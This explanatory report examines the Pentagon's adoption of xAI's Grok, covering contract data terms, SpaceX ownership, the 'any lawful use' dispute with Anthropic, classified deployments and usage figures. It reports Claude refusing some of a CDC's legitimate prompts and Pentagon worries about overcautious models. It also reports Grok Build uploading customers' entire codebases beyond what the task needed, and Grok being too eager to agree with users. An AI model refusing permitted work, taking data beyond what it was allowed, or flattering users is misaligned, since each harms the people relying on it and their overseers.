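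SpaceXSI's current *Terms of Service* (2026) for ordinary businesses are looser on training, because the promise not to train on customers' content is "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". They also offer a stricter option on storage, "zero data retention", under which the company deletes prompts and answers within an hour of completing a request. The Pentagon could presumably have negotiated something at least as strict, but it would then need a separate system to keep any official records.

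The Pentagon's two other suppliers on GenAI.mil have both made public statements about training on its data. Google Cloud (2025) said it never uses the department's data on the platform to train its public models. OpenAI said that data on the platform stays within the government environment and does not train or improve its "public or commercial models". Neither statement rules out training a private model for the Pentagon, which the department might well want.

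In its release on Grok's launch, the Department of War described Grok as "engineered for secure, consistent enterprise use" but did not mention training or logs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported a no-training assurance for ChatGPT but none for Grok. The omission is weak evidence of a problem, since xAI had already accepted a training ban for other agencies and may have accepted the same one here, though the Pentagon could easily have said so.

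### What federal rules require

Two general rules support the answer the senators wanted. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memo M-25-22, that their AI contracts must permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train public or commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. The memo applies to contracts agencies put out for bids from October 2025 on and exempts national security systems. xAI won its Pentagon contract in July 2025, so the memo may not cover that contract, though it could cover a later renewal.

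The Pentagon's standard clause for cloud services is broader. For years it has barred contractors from accessing, using or disclosing government data unless the contract specifically allows it, and this duty continues after the contract ends. If the agreement for Grok includes that clause, xAI needs permission to look at prompts for any purpose, not just training. But the Pentagon can also buy technology through flexible agreements for prototypes, which do not automatically include its standard clauses.

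The senators could therefore have asked more simply whether the Pentagon's agreement with xAI contained this clause and what exceptions it allowed. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office had raised the same issue in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025), saying there was no indication that the contract limited Musk's ability to collect and use data about national security and his competitors. Her office did not say it had seen the contract, so its statement does not show that the limits were missing.

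### Why SpaceX's ownership matters

SpaceX was launching satellites for the military and selling it satellite services before it bought xAI, and the Pentagon intends to use SpaceX's Starship rocket as the main heavy launcher for a planned network of 480 satellites, according to the trade publication SatNews. One company may therefore hold contracts for launches, satellites and AI.

Under the terms for GSA customers, an "affiliate" is any company that owns xAI, belongs to it or shares its owner. SpaceX became an affiliate the day it completed its purchase of xAI, so xAI could share confidential information, such as the official's notes on a rival's prices, with SpaceX staff who needed it for work on Grok. The same terms limit the use of that information to carrying out the agreement. A SpaceX sales team that used the notes to undercut the rival would be breaking the contract, and federal purchasing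 rules also treat that kind of unfair advantage as a conflict of interest.

This would be hard to detect, because a bid slightly below a rival's looks the same whether SpaceX guessed well or read the notes typed into Grok. A strong safeguard would store prompts where SpaceX employees cannot open them and have the Pentagon, rather than the company, keep the record of who tried to.

The Pentagon later called the supplier Starshield AI, which raises a further doubt. If xAI now shares staff or management with SpaceX's satellite business, a barrier between them would be harder to maintain than between separate companies. No public evidence suggests SpaceX has misused any Pentagon data. SpaceX is also not the only supplier on GenAI.mil with other interests, since Google competes for the department's cloud computing work.

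### Hegseth's data orders and servicemembers' records

The contracting official chose what to paste, but Hegseth's promise to make "all appropriate data" available for "AI exploitation" involves data that users don't have to enter themselves. In the January speech he ordered the CDAO to enforce the department's "data decrees", which predate both his tenure and Grok. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, issued them in May 2021. She told the department to share data as widely as possible, list it in common catalogs and store it in formats that other software can read. She also required controls on access, encryption and monitoring.

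In military usage, "exploitation", the word used in the letter, normally means getting useful information out of something. The practical change is that once engineers connect a database to an AI system, the software can retrieve records that the user has never opened, let alone pasted in. Privacy then depends on whether the software checks what each user has permission to see.

GenAI.mil has begun to make such connections. In June 2026 the CDAO announced that GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching the department's policies, would move onto the site, and linked the move to memos Hegseth had issued in January. Policies are much less sensitive than personnel files, and the announcement doesn't show that Grok, which arrived two months later, can search them. But the passages such a tool adds to a prompt would be an example of what the senators call "corpus generated inputs".

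The senators also asked whether any guardrails existed for servicemembers' data. The U.S. Marine Corps had one in February. Its *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, from January 2026, allowed controlled unclassified information on GenAI.mil but prohibited personal and health information. Military Times reported a similar ban in the Navy's guidance when Grok launched.

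The Marines' rule has since become much looser. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guidance page for Marines, cites a 29 November 2026 authorization that allows 36 categories of personal data, including Social Security numbers, biometrics, religious preference and information about children. The page tells Marines to enter only what a task needs. "Medical information" is permitted, but medical records and other protected health information are not, a distinction that a clerk could easily get wrong.

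The change is understandable because much military paperwork is about people, and a clerk can hardly draft an award or a transfer order without a name and rank. But the old ban protected servicemembers regardless of the supplier's contract, because their data was never supposed to reach the model. Their protection now depends more on the contract and the logs. The page does not distinguish between Grok and the other models on the site, and it lists connecting Marine Corps data sources as a future feature.

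### The feed from X

The first version of Grok on GenAI.mil probably didn't include the live feed of X posts that the Department of War had promised in December 2025. The launch announcement doesn't mention the feed, and the Pentagon is unlikely to have chosen to omit something it had presented as a major advantage. But the announcement may not have listed every feature. Carahsoft's *OneGov Offerings Available Now*, a reseller's page for government buyers, advertises Grok as "integrated with real-time data from X", so the feature is at least part of what the company sells to agencies.

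In their fourth question, the senators asked about X or another company receiving the Pentagon's prompts. This is a separate risk from posts coming in from X, which could mislead an analyst but don't by themselves reveal anything about the Pentagon. Whether a feed is accurate doesn't determine whether it keeps prompts private.

The two risks could be linked, depending on how the feed works. If Grok searches X live, it has to turn the user's request into a query and send it to X. An analyst who asks about unrest near a particular airfield might then reveal an interest in that airfield, even if the full prompt never leaves the government's system. The Pentagon could avoid this by copying posts into its own system and searching them there. In December, neither the Pentagon nor xAI explained which method they planned to use.

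Unreliable outside material is a problem for Gemini too. A defense official told DefenseScoop that Google's model on GenAI.mil drew by default on what looked like stored web pages, which he called "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could switch this off, but the official doubted most would know to look for the setting. If the X feed arrives, its effect may depend largely on whether it is on by default.

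### Leaks from Grok's other products

In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google's search results included more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. The users had pressed a "share" button, which created a web page they could send to others. Many apparently hadn't realized that search engines could find those pages too. Some of the chats contained personal details.

The leak is weak evidence about GenAI.mil because it came from a sharing feature in a consumer product, not from a break-in at xAI or an employee reading private chats. Google's search engine can't index pages behind a military login, and the Pentagon can leave out a public sharing button. The leak also doesn't set Grok apart from ChatGPT, which joined GenAI.mil on the same day. OpenAI had withdrawn a similar feature from ChatGPT a few weeks before the Grok leak, after the same kind of exposure.

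In a later, more worrying case, a security researcher found in July 2026 that Grok Build, the company's programming assistant, was uploading customers' entire codebases to storage the company controlled. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The files could include passwords and other secrets. Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded, though customers had no obvious way to check.

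This time, Grok Build uploaded data without anyone pressing a share button. But Grok Build is a different product from the Pentagon's version of Grok, and runs on a programmer's own computer with an open internet connection. On GenAI.mil, the network around the model should block uploads to outside servers, and the government's security testers would presumably look for them. However, the uploads from Grok Build appeared to stop without customers installing anything, which suggests that xAI could change the tool's behavior remotely. If it can do the same with the Pentagon's version, a security test before launch would not be enough.

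## Why did the Pentagon want Grok, and what rules applied?

The Pentagon wanted Grok because it wanted all the leading AI models, quickly and without limits set by their suppliers. Pete Hegseth made this case on 12 January 2026 at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas, where Musk introduced him. He said little about Grok itself beyond promising to launch it that month and thanking Musk's team.

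The speech was part of a larger package. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, lists three memoranda that the department issued on 9 January. One was the AI strategy, which contains most of the orders.

### The case for more models

Hegseth argued that the United States was in a military AI race, which the side that adopted and improved its tools fastest would win. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that his undersecretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, had emphasized that the department had long used too little AI. If he is right, delay is also harmful, because staff go on working without tools that could help them.

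The Department of War wrote in its strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well a model does what people intend.) This argument is fair for office work. A logistician can usually correct a poor summary, and without an approved chatbot may be tempted to paste notes into a public one.

The strategy applies the same preference for speed to combat, where it is much harder to defend. Its seven priority projects included both GenAI.mil and the development of AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

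The case for having several suppliers is stronger. Hegseth wanted the department to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and a department with only one supplier has no alternative when that company falls behind. The strategy also called for systems with replaceable parts, so that another company could connect its product without the original contractor's help.

Hegseth complained that a handful of companies had dominated defense work since the Cold War. He said SpaceX and Palantir had to sue the department to compete for its contracts. This is a reasonable answer to Senator Warren's point that xAI lacked a track record, since a department that always requires one will keep buying from the same companies.

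The setting still raised suspicions of favoritism. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) described the visit as further evidence that Musk was back in favor with the White House. That may have helped xAI. But the Pentagon had signed its agreement with the company three weeks before the visit and was also bringing in Musk's rivals, so its policy could explain the choice of Grok without favoritism.

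### What did Hegseth mean by "woke" AI?

"Department of War AI will not be woke," Hegseth said, according to the Department of War's transcript. Under this heading, the strategy objects to both "ideological tuning" that stops a model from answering truthfully and supplier policies that limit lawful military uses. A model can have either without the other. It might, for instance, answer every history question accurately but come with a contract that forbids its use in surveillance.

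The worry about truthfulness is legitimate, because an intelligence analyst can't rely on a model that adjusts facts to fit a social goal, even a well-meant one. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" in government cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings in its pictures.

Grok seemed to suit the Pentagon because Musk had pitched it as the alternative to rivals' "woke AI," as Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* notes. But a company can also tune a model in the opposite political direction, as xAI did with its July 2025 updates to Grok. A fair test of objectivity would penalize both.

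Hegseth's strategy gave the CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to create benchmarks for objectivity, but did not explain how to measure it. He promised Grok to three million people about three months before those benchmarks were due.

### The right to any lawful use

AI companies normally set usage policies that list what customers may not do with their models. The strategy gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the military use a model for anything the law allows and prevents the supplier from adding its own restrictions.

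The term changes only the contract, so a model may still refuse a lawful request because its developer trained it to. A supplier that accepts the term can still train its model not to praise Hitler, so the senators' concern about hateful output was compatible with the Pentagon's demand.

The best argument for the term is that the president and Congress should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove them but can't remove the head of an AI company. The Pentagon says a supplier should have no veto over a legal operation.

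Another, more practical argument is that a commander can hardly call Anthropic during a missile attack to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to make such calls in real time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what they said as an offer to permit exceptions, and finds no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

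The court's order also describes a case where a supplier's safeguards interfered with legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The incident supports the Pentagon's worry about overcautious models, but Anthropic worked with the agency to adapt the product, and the agency didn't need an unlimited right to use it.

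Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, but only software could combine them into a profile of each person. Its main objection on weapons was more practical than moral, since it said Claude was not yet reliable enough.

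xAI very probably accepted the lawful-use term. The Pentagon had told Anthropic in fall 2025 that it must do so to join GenAI.mil, and Grok joined in August 2026, after the deadline for putting the term in all contracts. On 24 February Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" such concerns. That remark suggests xAI was not alone, so the term set it apart from Anthropic more than from Google or OpenAI.

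### What the break with Anthropic meant for Grok

Anthropic was a difficult supplier to lose. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Hegseth told the company that its model had "exquisite capabilities". At the same meeting he gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. He might instead invoke a law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

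Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the designation. No American company had received that designation before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

Replacing Claude took longer than six months. Michael said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through, MeriTalk reported, and Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* cites a government lawyer's target of 30 September. The slow transition is good evidence for Hegseth's point about depending on one company. It also made any capable American model, including Grok, more useful to the department.

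The Pentagon signed its agreement for Grok before losing Anthropic, while it was still negotiating with the company. According to news coverage cited in the court's order, Hegseth was referring to those negotiations when he said in January that he would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, ruling that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael insisted a week later that Anthropic was still designated. The designation under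 the other law was still in place.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold that designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

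Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. In California, the government's appeal against Lin's March order was also still open in October. Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, because Lin accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

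### Which rules applied in early 2026?

The senators first asked what guidance and restrictions governed the department's use of AI. The department had many such rules, but few were written for office chatbots.

The broadest rules were five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020, during Trump's first term: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For a chatbot like Grok, "traceable" would mean that staff understand how the system works and where its data came from. "Reliable" would mean testing it for its intended jobs, and "governable" would mean being able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The "equitable" principle, which commits the department to reducing unintended bias, is the most relevant to a chatbot that attacked someone over a Jewish-sounding surname.

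The department's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before the military develops or fields them, but the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It would matter if the military built Grok into a weapon, but it has almost no bearing on someone using Grok to write a market survey. The department can rewrite its own directive, which helps explain why Anthropic also wanted a limit in its contract.

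Staff using generative AI in their daily work had to follow Hegseth's December 2025 memo on GenAI.mil and any restrictions from their own service. At the time, for example, the Marine Corps banned entering personal information.

The White House budget office also issued two memos in April 2025 with rules for how agencies use and buy AI. The memo on use requires testing and human oversight for "high-impact" systems, meaning those that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. Using AI to rank soldiers for promotion might count, unlike using it to draft a travel form.

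Trump's July 2025 order also required language models bought by the government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In December, the budget office told agencies to write this requirement into their contracts. Grok's posts praising Hitler would have breached it, as Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, effectively conceded to Senator Rosen.

It is less certain that these White House rules applied to GenAI.mil, because they make exceptions for national security systems. Federal law excludes routine administrative software, such as payroll and logistics systems, from that category. Much of the work on GenAI.mil sounds routine, which is a good argument that the rules applied, but the Pentagon could cite the site's military users and sensitive data to argue that they did not.

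In late 2024, President Biden's administration had also barred national security agencies from using AI to violate constitutional rights or to automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. Michigan Public reported in January that it was unclear whether those limits were still in force.

### What did the January strategy change?

The strategy required the CDAO to bring all the department's existing AI guidance into line with the new priorities, but did not repeal these rules one by one. When the senators asked a month later whether the department planned to revise its guidance, Hegseth had already ordered it to do so.

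Hegseth explicitly rejected one of the department's own five AI principles, saying, "Gone are the days of equitable AI." His new definition of responsible AI omitted traceability and the ability to shut a system down, and the strategy left unclear whether those commitments still applied.

He also created a waiver team, the "Barrier Removal Board", which made the remaining rules easier to set aside. The ethical principles and most of the weapons directive are department policy rather than statute, so the board could in theory waive large parts of both. It is unknown whether the board waived anything for Grok.

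The strategy listed testing, security approvals and contracting as possible "blockers". In the speech, Hegseth said, "You want to block? You can work somewhere else." He was presumably referring to pointless delay, but a tester who finds a real fault also causes a delay, and staff who heard him might hesitate to report one. The department's responsible-AI team was among those raising concerns about Grok.

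The 30-day target adds to the pressure. xAI sometimes releases new versions of Grok weeks apart, so a reviewer who spent two months on each model would fall behind.

The strategy also required the CDAO to measure how fast the department deployed AI, how much staff used it and how much it helped their missions. Future funding would depend mainly on the measures of use and impact. Apart from the objectivity benchmarks, the strategy included no comparable measure of errors or harmful answers. This is a weakness because a chatbot that flatters its users may be very popular, and one of the faults GSA staff saw in Grok was that it was too eager to agree.

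### Does the argument work for Grok in particular?

Wanting several suppliers is a good reason to look for alternatives to Gemini, but it doesn't show that Grok was safe enough to be one of them. A second model protects the department if the first supplier fails or withdraws, but each further model adds less protection. Grok came after both Gemini and ChatGPT, and the department still had to test it as thoroughly as the others.

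A backup also has to be able to do the work, and Gregory Allen, the former Pentagon AI strategist, doubted in February that Grok matched Claude on everything the department cared about. Grok could still be useful for some tasks, or as a second opinion, since different models tend to make different mistakes.

The government's arguments against Anthropic make the case for Grok harder to defend. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Judge Lin AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that an appeals judge in the other case called the technology "a fundamental black box". Michael had written in March that such models are "acutely vulnerable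 to manipulation" and could contain hidden biases.

All of this applies to Grok too. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and based its case on whether it could trust Anthropic. By accepting the lawful-use term, xAI gave the Pentagon a reason to trust that it would not withhold its product. That is valuable, but it doesn't show whether Grok's answers are accurate, or whether xAI controls changes to Grok better than it did in 2025.

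The evidence in Anthropic's case also suggests how the Pentagon could have reassured the senators. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic delivers a fixed model, which it cannot alter or shut down once the military has installed it. Before each new version is used, the department and its cloud providers test the model's answers to realistic prompts. If the Pentagon receives Grok in the same way, xAI could not change the installed model, though somebody would still control the system prompt and filters around it. Hegseth did not describe any such arrangement in his speech at Starbase, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond to reporters' questions afterward about Grok's problems.

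## What did the Pentagon do with Grok after the letter?

The Pentagon soon went beyond the plan the senators had written about. On 23 February 2026, two weeks after their letter, news broke that it would let the military use Grok on classified systems. In June the Pentagon's AI chief credited Grok with a role in strikes on Iran. The office version that had worried the senators arrived only on 31 August, seven months after the date Hegseth had given.

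### Onto the classified networks

An unnamed Defense Department official confirmed the February deal to reporters, and xAI did not respond to their questions. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that before the deal, Claude was the only model on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. The military had used Claude, through the contractor Palantir, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

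xAI had accepted the lawful-use term that Anthropic was refusing. The news came out the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, so he could now point to a replacement. It was not yet a very convincing one. Defense officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could do all of its work. Several of the government's own reviewers had also raised concerns about Grok by then.

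OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon five days later. It also allows lawful use but limits domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions made without a human, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. OpenAI says it can enforce these limits partly by running its own safety systems and supplying its models through the cloud rather than installing them on weapons. So a company could accept the Pentagon's condition and still negotiate some limits. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has announced any such limits for Grok.

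On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, so some news reports mention only seven. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold secret data, and Impact Level 7 networks, which hold top secret and other highly sensitive data.

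The Pentagon named neither xAI nor Grok, but it presumably meant Grok when it listed SpaceX, which had owned xAI since February.

An agreement did not necessarily mean a company's AI was ready to use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much, if anything, it was paying. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) notes that it also left unclear whether every company had full security authorization. SpaceX may have been ahead of most of the others. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the department had already deployed SpaceX's and OpenAI's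 tools for use in military scenarios.

Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the dispute with Anthropic had taught the department that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Avoiding reliance on one partner also makes the Pentagon less dependent on Grok. If Grok proves unreliable, the department should be able to drop it more easily than it could drop Claude.

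Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the agreements as "long overdue". She told DefenseScoop that people learn faster that models differ when they can compare several models' answers. She also said the Pentagon must train its staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

The contracts remained secret. On 6 July Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full terms of the contracts with all eight companies, and for any differences between xAI's February agreement and the companies' May agreements. She wrote that the department had disclosed nothing about the contracts except that they permit lawful use on classified systems. It is therefore unclear whether SpaceX's May agreement replaced xAI's February deal, added to it, or was the same deal announced again.

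### Did Grok help the military strike Iran?

One claim about Grok's military use comes from a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges that xAI is illegally polluting the air from a data center near Memphis. The Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that national security depends on the site. It supported the request with a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office.

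*Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes Stanley as writing on 15 June that Grok had "enabled U.S. forces" to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. That averages about one target every three minutes.

This is much better evidence than an anonymous tip, because Stanley is named, runs the responsible office and was writing under oath. But "enabled" is vague. It could mean that Grok suggested targets, sorted intelligence reports, or only helped move ammunition and write up plans. Stanley wrote that Grok could support military planning, summarize reports, predict supply needs and analyze enemy positions. He also called the data center vital to missions that included targeting. None of this establishes that Grok chose a target. The story's headline, that the military used Grok "to launch thousands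 of missiles", goes further than the words the story quotes.

Stanley also had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, because the government was trying to protect the data center. The passages that Fields quotes don't include an error rate or the number of targets the military could have struck in the same time without Grok.

The timing raises another doubt. The war was under way by March, and Axios had described Claude as the only model on the relevant systems as late as 23 February. If Stanley meant the opening days of the war, Grok went from a signed agreement to use in combat very quickly. xAI had announced work on models for classified use in December 2025, so it may have had a version nearly ready. Even so, a supporting role for Grok is more plausible than a central one.

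If Stanley's account is even partly right, the military used Grok in a war months before acquisition officials could use it for market research on GenAI.mil. The senators had asked about bigotry, sexual content and privacy, but in wartime planning it is more urgent to know how often Grok gets a location or a building's purpose wrong.

### Why did the office version take so long?

Grok launched on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to an article by the Pentagon's news service that the Air Force Personnel Center republished. Some reporters thought it was already there in February. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) said the site had added Grok three days before Christmas, and Axios wrote that Grok was available on the military's unclassified systems. Both had probably mistaken the December agreement for a launch, because in late February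 the Pentagon's spokesman was still looking forward to Grok's arrival on the site.

The Pentagon has not publicly explained the delay. The best clue comes from a former defense official who helped test models for the site and called the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The team has to find enough computing power, track users and their different security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the protected environment, and the NSA looks for ways attackers could get into it or the model could get out.

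The official was describing the process for leading models in general, but ChatGPT's history suggests that Grok's wait was fairly normal. Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February, and an OpenAI official said in June that it would go live in early July, according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). It arrived on 31 August, the same day as Grok. ChatGPT therefore took between six and seven months from the start of work, and Grok took just over eight from the signing of its agreement.

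That leaves a month or two that could be due to something specific to Grok, such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI or the reviewers' safety concerns. The Pentagon may also have held back whichever model was ready first to launch both together. No official or news report has linked the delay to the senators' letter, and ChatGPT, which they hadn't asked about, was late too. The most likely explanation is that Hegseth's January promise to have Grok running within weeks was never realistic. His strategy called for new models within 30 days of their public release, which looks very hard to achieve if the security work takes more than half a year.

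### The launch of Grok for Government

What the Pentagon launched was an assistant for office work, with accreditation for CUI at IL5.

The Department of War's launch release did not explain the three reasoning modes, but Fast presumably gives quick answers, Expert spends longer working through a problem, and Auto chooses between them. Staff can set up workspaces to suit their jobs and continue projects over time instead of starting each chat from scratch.

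The "playbooks" may be the most useful feature for the military, whose members change posts every few years and take their knowledge with them. A supply sergeant could save a procedure for ordering spare parts, for example, and a successor could run it with Grok. The successor would also inherit any errors in the playbook.

The Pentagon promised that Grok would help the armed forces carry out missions "faster and with greater precision", but its two examples were market research and supply chains. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov on background that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. It is less clear whether any rule prevents such use. When NOTUS asked about intelligence analysis, targeting and decisions to use force, a Pentagon official said the site's tools were certified for controlled unclassified information (CUI), but did not address those activities.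 The certification limits what data staff may enter but not how they may use the answers. An officer could not paste in a secret target list, but could presumably ask for help with an unclassified part of an operation.

The launch release did not mention the safeguards the senators had asked about. The Pentagon did not say how Grok would handle antisemitic or sexual requests, whether anyone had compared it with Gemini and ChatGPT, or who could see the logs. Press releases rarely contain test results, so the department may have done this work without publishing it.

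Some of these gaps also apply to ChatGPT. The Pentagon did not say, for instance, whether OpenAI's limits on surveillance and weapons cover the version on GenAI.mil. But an OpenAI executive promised "clear safeguards", and a person familiar with the company's work told Vincent that staff were getting the 5.4 Terra model, with GPT-5.6 Terra to follow soon. xAI and SpaceX did not respond to questions. Knowing the model lets anyone look up the developer's published tests of it, which nobody outside the project can do for the Pentagon's Grok.

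There was still a reasonable safety argument for the launch. NOTUS reports that in June the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had warned that "shadow AI", meaning AI tools staff use without permission, could leak data. Staff who prefer Grok now have less reason to use the public app for work. The Air Force Personnel Center article also says the department offers free training for each model on the site, but it doesn't say whether the training covers the models' typical mistakes.

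### How many officials actually use Grok?

The 1.7 million users the Pentagon cited when it launched Grok were users of GenAI.mil, not of Grok. They had all started using the site before the launch, when it offered Gemini. The site was already growing quickly without Grok, from 1.1 million users in February to 1.3 million by 1 May.

Defense One reported that 1.3 million people were "regularly using" the site in late April, but a few days later the Pentagon claimed only that this many "have used" it.

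The best evidence about Grok itself comes from before the launch, and mostly from civilian agencies. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) analyzed the government's inventory of how agencies used AI in 2025. More than 400 entries named a supplier:

| Supplier of the underlying model or product | Entries |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, including Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
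| Google and other Alphabet products | 33 |
| Anthropic | 26 |
| xAI | 3 |

Grok appeared three times in the inventory in connection with more ambitious projects, all of them limited tests or pilots at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. The government's personnel office and the Department of Health and Human Services also reported using Grok for simple everyday tasks such as first drafts and social media posts.

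These numbers probably make Grok look somewhat less popular than it was. Many agencies left the supplier's name blank, and they disagreed about what counted as one use. Grok also started late, since its 42-cent offer to agencies began only at the end of September 2025, whereas agencies had been using ChatGPT since at least January. OpenAI's total includes Copilot, which some offices may have chosen mainly because they already used Microsoft's software. But Google and Anthropic didn't have that advantage, yet each had at least eight times as many entries as xAI.

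FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reported in April 2026 that the Treasury Department was also using Grok to some degree. The Agriculture Department was sponsoring xAI's FedRAMP application, which could take a couple of years, but three of the department's IT staff told Reuters that they weren't aware of anyone there using Grok.

xAI also lost a bid in April to build a Grok-based product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the decision said Grok had not met the department's requirements. The source apparently did not say which ones, so the rejection could have been about security, accuracy or something as mundane as a missing feature.

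The inventory does not cover the Pentagon, and the evidence about the Pentagon's use of Grok comes from a single unnamed source. This person told Reuters that Grok was "just not the best model out there" and that many staff preferred its competitors. According to the source, people at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, generally did not use Grok. They used Gemini for engineering analysis and favored Claude for coding, writing and research.

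That report is useful evidence about DARPA but weak evidence about three million people, most of whom do much less technical work and could not yet use Grok on GenAI.mil. It also doesn't necessarily contradict the statement Stanley made about Iran four weeks later. Researchers who can choose their tools may avoid Grok while planners elsewhere use it because it is built into their system.

By early December 2026 the Pentagon had apparently not published any figure for Grok's use on GenAI.mil. No incident, new contract or restriction specific to the Pentagon's Grok seemed to have become public since the launch. The lack of reported incidents is only mildly reassuring, because the public can't see Grok's answers on the site. The most important later change was probably the Marine Corps' decision in November to allow many kinds of personal data on the site.

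## Could the senators compel an answer, and did anyone get one?

The six senators had no legal power to make Hegseth answer them. By early December 2026, nine months after their deadline, no reply seemed to be public, though he may have sent one privately. When reporters asked in September 2025 whether he would answer an earlier letter about xAI from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department "responds directly to the author" of such letters, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*. The public would probably learn of an answer only if the senators released it.

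### What does the silence suggest?

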